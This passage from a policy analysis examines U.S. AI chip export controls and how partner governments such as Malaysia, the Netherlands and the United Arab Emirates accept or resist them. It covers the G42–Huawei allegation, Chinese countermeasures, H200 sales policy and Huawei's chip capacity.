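In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a more direct allegation about G42, a company from a partner country. According to Middle East Eye's summary of the report, U.S. intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given Huawei technology that helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times cited two sources for G42's role. FDD (2025) identified the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17 and said the technology was meant to improve their targeting and flight systems, but it relied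 on the Financial Times report and does not independently confirm the allegation.

The allegation deserves attention because it concerns a specific transfer and military use, but the public evidence is thin. Unnamed people described intelligence that the U.S. government has not released. Even if their account is correct, G42 may not have known what Huawei would do with the technology.

Before the missile report appeared, G42 had denied a broader accusation that it had connections to the Chinese government or its military industries. It issued the denial in January 2024, after the chairman of a congressional committee asked the Commerce Department to investigate the company.

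G42's commercial links to China are better established. The Wire China reported that Pegasus, a company associated with G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, opened a Chinese subsidiary in 2015 and signed an agreement with Huawei two years later. Those links make the allegation that G42 supplied missile technology more plausible, but they do not prove it.

In December 2023 G42 promised to stop using Chinese hardware suppliers and buy from American ones. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times, as quoted by Fortune (2023). By February 2024 the company said it had also sold its investments in China. A White House official later welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 because it had pushed out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024).

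The promises followed close American attention. According to a Wall Street Journal account summarised by the Jerusalem Post, the CIA sent an officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess G42. Emirati officials learned from him what Washington wanted changed. G42 replaced Chinese technology and accepted more security requirements before the Microsoft deal.

Other Gulf companies were willing to make similar choices. In May 2024 the head of Alat, a Saudi state-owned manufacturing company, said it would withdraw its investments from China if the United States asked.

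G42's promise on suppliers would not have prevented the alleged transfer, because it limited what G42 bought from China and the allegation is that technology went from G42 to Huawei. The alleged transfer also came before the promise, so it would not show that G42 broke it. A useful assurance would cover sales, computing services, research and staff, as well as equipment purchases. G42 now has licence-free access to American chips, and the public cannot check whether the U.S.–Emirati framework contains such an assurance because the framework is unpublished.

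### Three ways to define the ban

A government can ban dealings with companies on a list, with companies they own, or with anyone who will use the goods or services for a military purpose.

| Test | Military users it misses | Civilian work it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Named list | New companies and unlisted subsidiaries | Civilian departments of a listed university or company |
| Ownership | Suppliers with no listed owner, or with listed owners just below the threshold | Subsidiaries that do no military work |
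| End use | Buyers who lie, or who change the use later | Honest buyers whom cautious sellers refuse |

Lists are the easiest to apply, because a customs officer can compare a name on a form with a published list. The agreement with Malaysia relied partly on this method. But lists can be slow to catch a company. Phytium operated for more than six years before BIS listed it. Lists can also be too broad. After the Harbin Institute of Technology was listed, even students who had nothing to do with weapons lost access to the American engineering software MATLAB.

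The suspended BIS rule would add an ownership test for companies at least half owned by listed firms. Listed firms' stakes would be added together, so two stakes of 25% would reach the threshold, but a single stake of 49% would not. BIS issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it that November after trade talks with China, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (2025).

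Ownership records are often incomplete. Under the rule, a seller that knew its customer had a listed owner but could not find out how large the stake was had to get a licence, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*. This made it harder to avoid the controls by hiding ownership, but it could also stop trade with a company whose listed shareholder owned only 2%. The test would not necessarily have caught Phytium, because its listed co-founder was one of three founding investors.

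An end-use test most directly targets what governments want to prevent. It would have covered Phytium's sale to the missile researchers without banning its office computers. It also requires the most work from sellers and officials, who have to find out how chips are used after delivery, because a buyer can switch a chip from designing medicines to simulating missiles within a month.

A partner with few investigators would probably do best to start with a shared list and an ownership test that stops listed companies from working through subsidiaries. It could then save detailed end-use checks for large computing contracts, weapons-related research and other work where a mistake would matter most. It would also need the power to add names itself, because its police and banks may learn about a military supplier before the U.S. government does.

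## Why partner governments accept, resist or leave these agreements

When a partner government blocks Chinese military suppliers, requires licences for chip exports or inspects data centres, its companies may lose Chinese customers and investors, and China may retaliate against industries unrelated to chips. The government also has to find staff who can investigate buyers, and it gives up some freedom to decide whom its companies deal with. In return, it can gain American chips, better access to the American market and closer defence ties, or at least keep what it already has.

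These agreements benefit some people in a partner country and hurt others. A data centre company in Johor gains directly from a supply of Nvidia chips, while Chinese retaliation might hurt a carmaker or a durian farmer. If the losers have more political influence, a government may turn down terms that would benefit the country overall.

### Malaysia in December 2026

Malaysia depends on investment from both the United States and China. Of the investment it approved across all industries in the first nine months of 2026, about RM60 billion came from American investors and about RM38 billion from Chinese investors. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the total, or RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion), as Mustaffa reported in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

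Some of that investment may never arrive. Bankers said in mid-November that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). BIS did not announce its rule on remote access until three days later, so the Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls probably caused much of the delay. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors were more selective but had not left, and that projects relying on Chinese customers could struggle to raise money.

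Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept U.S. conditions on American companies but nothing "beyond this threshold", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said the condition requires American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. Malaysia would not agree to stop Chinese or other companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets.

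If his words are taken literally, Anwar accepted a condition that is not in the November rule and did not address the rule's actual conditions. The rule controls chips going into Malaysian data centres, not chips leaving American-owned factories. It also exempts American companies from the new licence requirement.

Anwar could accept U.S. limits on whom Nvidia may supply and still tell Beijing that his government treats all investors alike. Nvidia is an American company, and he had already called conditions on American companies fair in an interview summarised in The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026). If a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor could not get Nvidia chips, it could still keep its building, staff and investment approval, and Malaysia would not have banned anybody.

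That solution fails when enforcement depends on Malaysia's powers. For example, if a local operator does not need more American chips, only Malaysia could force it to stop renting its existing ones to a Chinese company. Anwar's position also conflicts with the backfill promise in Malaysia's unratified trade agreement with the United States, because a Chinese-owned factory in Penang that made restricted chips for China could be doing what that promise forbids.

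Malaysian ministers want others to bear more of the burden of enforcement. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centres should comply with the U.S. rule, but asked for evidence, including shipping manifests, before Malaysia acted against any tenant accused of reexporting chips. Anwar said foreign investors who wanted the government's help protecting supply chains should pay for it.

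On 6 December, Anwar said negotiations were continuing and told two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the impact of the restrictions, which could affect tens of thousands of workers. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he had also discussed the matter with Singapore's prime minister and wanted Southeast Asian countries to take a common position. Four of the five countries that BIS singled out belong to ASEAN, the regional association. Each has a reason to settle with Washington first and draw data centres away from its neighbours, which makes a common position useful to them but will also make it hard to keep.

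### The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates

The Netherlands is an American ally under the NATO treaty. The Emirates has close defence ties to the United States but no such treaty.

| | Malaysia | Netherlands | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it wants from the United States | Nvidia chips, investment, lower tariffs | Parts for ASML's machines, military protection | Nvidia chips, weapons, military protection |
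| What China could withhold | Investment and data centre customers | Orders for ASML, minerals, basic chips | Trade, investment, cheap telecoms equipment |
| What it has resisted | Limits on Chinese investors | Automatic copying of U.S. rules | Removing Huawei from its phone networks |

The Dutch government can bargain harder than Malaysia's because nobody can replace ASML, whereas a data centre planned for Johor could go to another country. But a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch manufacturer of basic chips, shows how quickly China can hurt a treaty ally. BIS put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. On 29 September 2025, BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the same restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, including Nexperia.

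The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take power to block Nexperia's decisions. He cited bad management and the risk that technology would leave Europe, and denied acting for the United States. Court documents later showed that U.S. officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the coming rule.

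China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. The chips cost very little, but cars need hundreds of them, and within weeks Honda had stopped production at a plant in Mexico. After Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached a trade truce at the end of October, China began to allow shipments and the United States suspended the affiliates rule, which had helped draw the Dutch government into the dispute only weeks earlier. Karremans suspended the Dutch order on 19 November.

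The Emirates has accepted some American demands and refused others. In 2020 the United States agreed to sell it F-35 fighter aircraft, but U.S. officials worried about Huawei equipment in Emirati phone networks. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, limits on how it could use the aircraft, and cost. Two years later the Emirati AI company G42 promised to stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. According to Fudan University, the conditions the Emirates accepted in 2025 for American AI chips included removing Huawei equipment.

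Replacing Huawei across a national phone network costs much more than keeping it out of one company's data centres. The Emirates also had a substitute for the F-35, having ordered 80 French Rafale fighters that same month, but no equally good substitute for Nvidia's chips.

### Chinese warnings and laws against foreign sanctions

In April 2025 China's commerce ministry said it would retaliate against any country that made a trade deal with the United States at China's expense. That November it expressed "grave concerns" to Malaysia about the trade agreement Anwar had just signed. A year later Anwar said that Beijing had raised no concerns about Malaysia's technology arrangements with Washington. Beijing may have stopped worrying once Malaysia declined to carry out the agreement, but Anwar also has an interest in playing down any friction with China.

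China's foreign ministry called the remote access rule "typical economic coercion" and said it broke understandings between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement threatened the five countries, even though their companies now need licences and may have to turn Chinese customers away. China has good reason to threaten Washington instead, because punishing Malaysia would make it more dependent on the United States.

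Chinese law can still expose a partner's companies to liability for following U.S. rules. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids anyone to carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese companies or citizens, and lets those harmed sue in Chinese courts. Rules issued earlier that year let the commerce ministry order companies in China not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. If a Johor operator cancelled a Chinese customer's contract because of a U.S. rule, the customer could seek damages in China, which would matter if the operator had a subsidiary or was owed money there. A Malaysian law requiring the cancellation would give the operator a defence in Malaysian courts, but not necessarily in Chinese ones.

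In October 2025, China used the law against a company from an American ally. It barred Chinese companies and individuals from dealing with five American subsidiaries of the South Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, which it accused of helping a U.S. investigation of Chinese shipping. In November, China suspended the measure for a year as part of the truce. The case did not involve chips, but any company that gives U.S. officials evidence about a Chinese customer could face similar treatment.

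### Minerals and AI models

China's control of minerals is a stronger threat because it can disrupt whole industries. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its controls on chipmaking machines, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would need licences. China produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium, which goes into chips for radar and power electronics. In December 2024, China banned sales of both metals to the United States and forbade companies in other countries from passing them on, much as U.S. reexport rules do.

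The rules China announced in October 2025 went further. They would have required a foreign manufacturer to get a Chinese licence for certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, whereas the general U.S. rule for products going to China starts at 25% American content. China suspended its rules for a year as part of the truce, then extended the pause by two months (Fitzgerald, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*, 2026). Factories in Japan and Germany also benefit from the pause, but their governments have no control over whether the truce continues.

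On 16 October 2026 China proposed similar controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A Malaysian bank could therefore use a restricted Chinese model online but might need Beijing's approval to install it in its own data centre. The draft exempts technology already released as open source, so it would barely affect the Chinese models that foreign companies download most often.

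The draft weakens one of China's selling points to partners choosing between suppliers. Chinese officials present their technology as free of political conditions, but a country that built its public services on restricted Chinese models would need China's permission as well.

### Five attempts at pressure

In 2023, American and European diplomats warned Malaysia about the risks of using Huawei in the country's second 5G network. The government left the choice to the operator, U Mobile, which picked Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE.

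On 19 May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips by 2026 as part of a national AI project. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, drew attention to the plan online. The next day the deputy minister's office withdrew the announcement without explanation, and the trade ministry said the project was private. BIS had warned a week earlier that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate U.S. rules. According to Fudan University, such warnings rest on the principle that a company may not take part in any transaction involving an item it knows is connected with a violation. Malaysia was also trying to avoid new limits on its purchases from Nvidia.

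| Case | What U.S. officials wanted | What they could offer or withhold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emirates, 2021 | Limits on Huawei in phone networks | F-35 fighters | The Emirates suspended the talks |
| South Korea, 2022 | Controls on exports to Russia | Exemption from U.S. licensing | New controls within weeks |
| Malaysia, 2023–2025 | No Huawei in the second 5G network | Mostly warnings | U Mobile chose Huawei and ZTE |
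| G42, 2023 | An end to Chinese hardware | AI chips and an American investor | G42 agreed |
| Malaysia, May 2025 | No Ascend chips in a national project | Nvidia chips | The government disowned the project |

The demands that succeeded were fairly narrow, and U.S. officials controlled something the other side could not easily get elsewhere. These five well-known cases are not a fair sample, because governments that concede in private leave no record. Still, the pattern fits Anwar's behaviour in 2026, when Malaysia cut off seven named companies within about a week but refused to exclude Chinese investors in general.

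### H200 sales and the affiliates rule

A partner also has to guess whether the United States will keep its own controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25% of the revenue. BIS changed its licensing policy in January 2026 to allow these sales.

Under the rules Covington (2026) describes, an American laboratory must test the chips, or a sample of them, before they go to China. Because TSMC makes them in Taiwan, they presumably have to enter the United States first and incur a new 25% import tariff. The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay American customers' orders. The total computing power it sends to China cannot exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same chip, so Nvidia could sell China one H200 for every two it had sold at home.

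The policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes that it will refuse applications to send the same chip to China from another country. A reseller in Singapore holding H200s must therefore turn away a buyer in Shanghai whom Nvidia could supply from California. The security reason for this difference is that U.S. officials can examine a shipment before it leaves the United States. To Singapore, however, Washington appears to be exempting a company that pays from a restriction it still applies to its partners.

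The affiliates rule has been just as changeable. Its suspension now lasts until 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce with China expires. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will consider the public comments on the rule in later rulemaking, so the rule may change before it takes effect again. A partner that had copied it in October 2025 would have had stricter controls than the United States within weeks.

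Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the day the remote access rule took effect. Ng reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) that the hour-long meeting left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship. The meeting did not stop enforcement, as BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List four days later. Ng expected the two leaders to meet again in Miami in December, before the truce runs out.

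### The argument over flexibility

Like supporters of chip rentals, the administration's supporters think a controlled supply works better than a ban. According to Fudan University, they reason that limits on performance and quantity could keep Chinese companies permanently behind. Flexibility also gave the United States something to trade for minerals. If Washington had kept the affiliates rule in October 2025, China might have enforced its rare earth rules, which would have hurt manufacturers in allied countries as well as the United States.

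Critics reply that each exchange teaches China to create a new threat and then trade its removal for concessions. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) called the H200 policy a "pay-to-play scheme" that set a harmful precedent for future negotiations. CNAS researchers argued that exporting every chip that now qualified could narrow the American lead, according to Fudan University.

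Critics argue that a partner government will not give up Chinese business to support controls that Washington may trade away. The Dutch experience with Nexperia supports this argument. So does the truce, because two presidents can quickly settle matters that a partner's parliament may need a year to write into law.

Malaysia's behaviour is evidence against the strongest version of this claim. Its trade minister told data centres to comply with the remote access rule two days after BIS announced it, even though BIS had eased H200 sales to China ten months earlier. Malaysian companies needed American chips whether or not U.S. policy was consistent. Inconsistency seems to matter more when Washington asks for something permanent, such as a new statute or a promise to follow all future U.S. rules. A partner can withdraw an instruction to data centres within days if U.S. policy changes.

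U.S. policy could also become stricter. According to Rhodium Group, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the November rule, although BIS issued it, and the Democrats won control of Congress that month. Partners that wait for looser controls might therefore get worse terms.

### Would strict terms push partners towards Huawei?

Opponents of strict controls often warn that countries denied American chips will buy Chinese ones. Whether they can depends on how many good chips Huawei can spare.

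Huawei's new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, will perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to the company's published plans. Its total processing performance (TPP) is therefore 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, about half that of Nvidia's H200, which went on sale in 2024. The older Ascend 910C has a higher TPP, roughly 12,800. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026.

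Suppose the Emirates wanted to replace the 35,000 GB300 chips that the United States approved for G42 in November 2025. At 16 bits, each GB300 has a score of about 40,000, so the number of 910Cs needed would be:

35,000 × 40,000 ÷ 12,800 ≈ 109,000

One customer's order would take almost a fifth of planned annual output. The 910Cs would also use more electricity for the same work, and G42's engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. Huawei can partly make up for slower chips by linking thousands of them, which suits a country with cheap energy better than one with an overloaded grid.

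Huawei does not publish its exports of AI chips, but there is little sign that they are large. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand only a few thousand chips of an older model. Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips badly enough to smuggle them and rent them abroad. They would have much less reason to do either if Huawei could already meet demand at home.

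There is better evidence that controls help Chinese chipmakers inside China. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* cites an AP report from June 2026 that U.S. controls had sped up the growth of China's chipmakers and weakened Nvidia there. But strict U.S. terms are unlikely to be the only reason for the shift to domestic chips, because Beijing has also restricted American chips that Washington was willing to sell. In January 2026 it reportedly told companies that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases such as university research, according to Covington.

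Partners can still threaten to turn to Huawei during negotiations, and the threat will become more believable if Chinese chip production grows. If production matches Rhodium Group's faster forecast, a government renegotiating its chip supply at the end of the decade could have the real alternative to Nvidia that Malaysia lacks in 2026.
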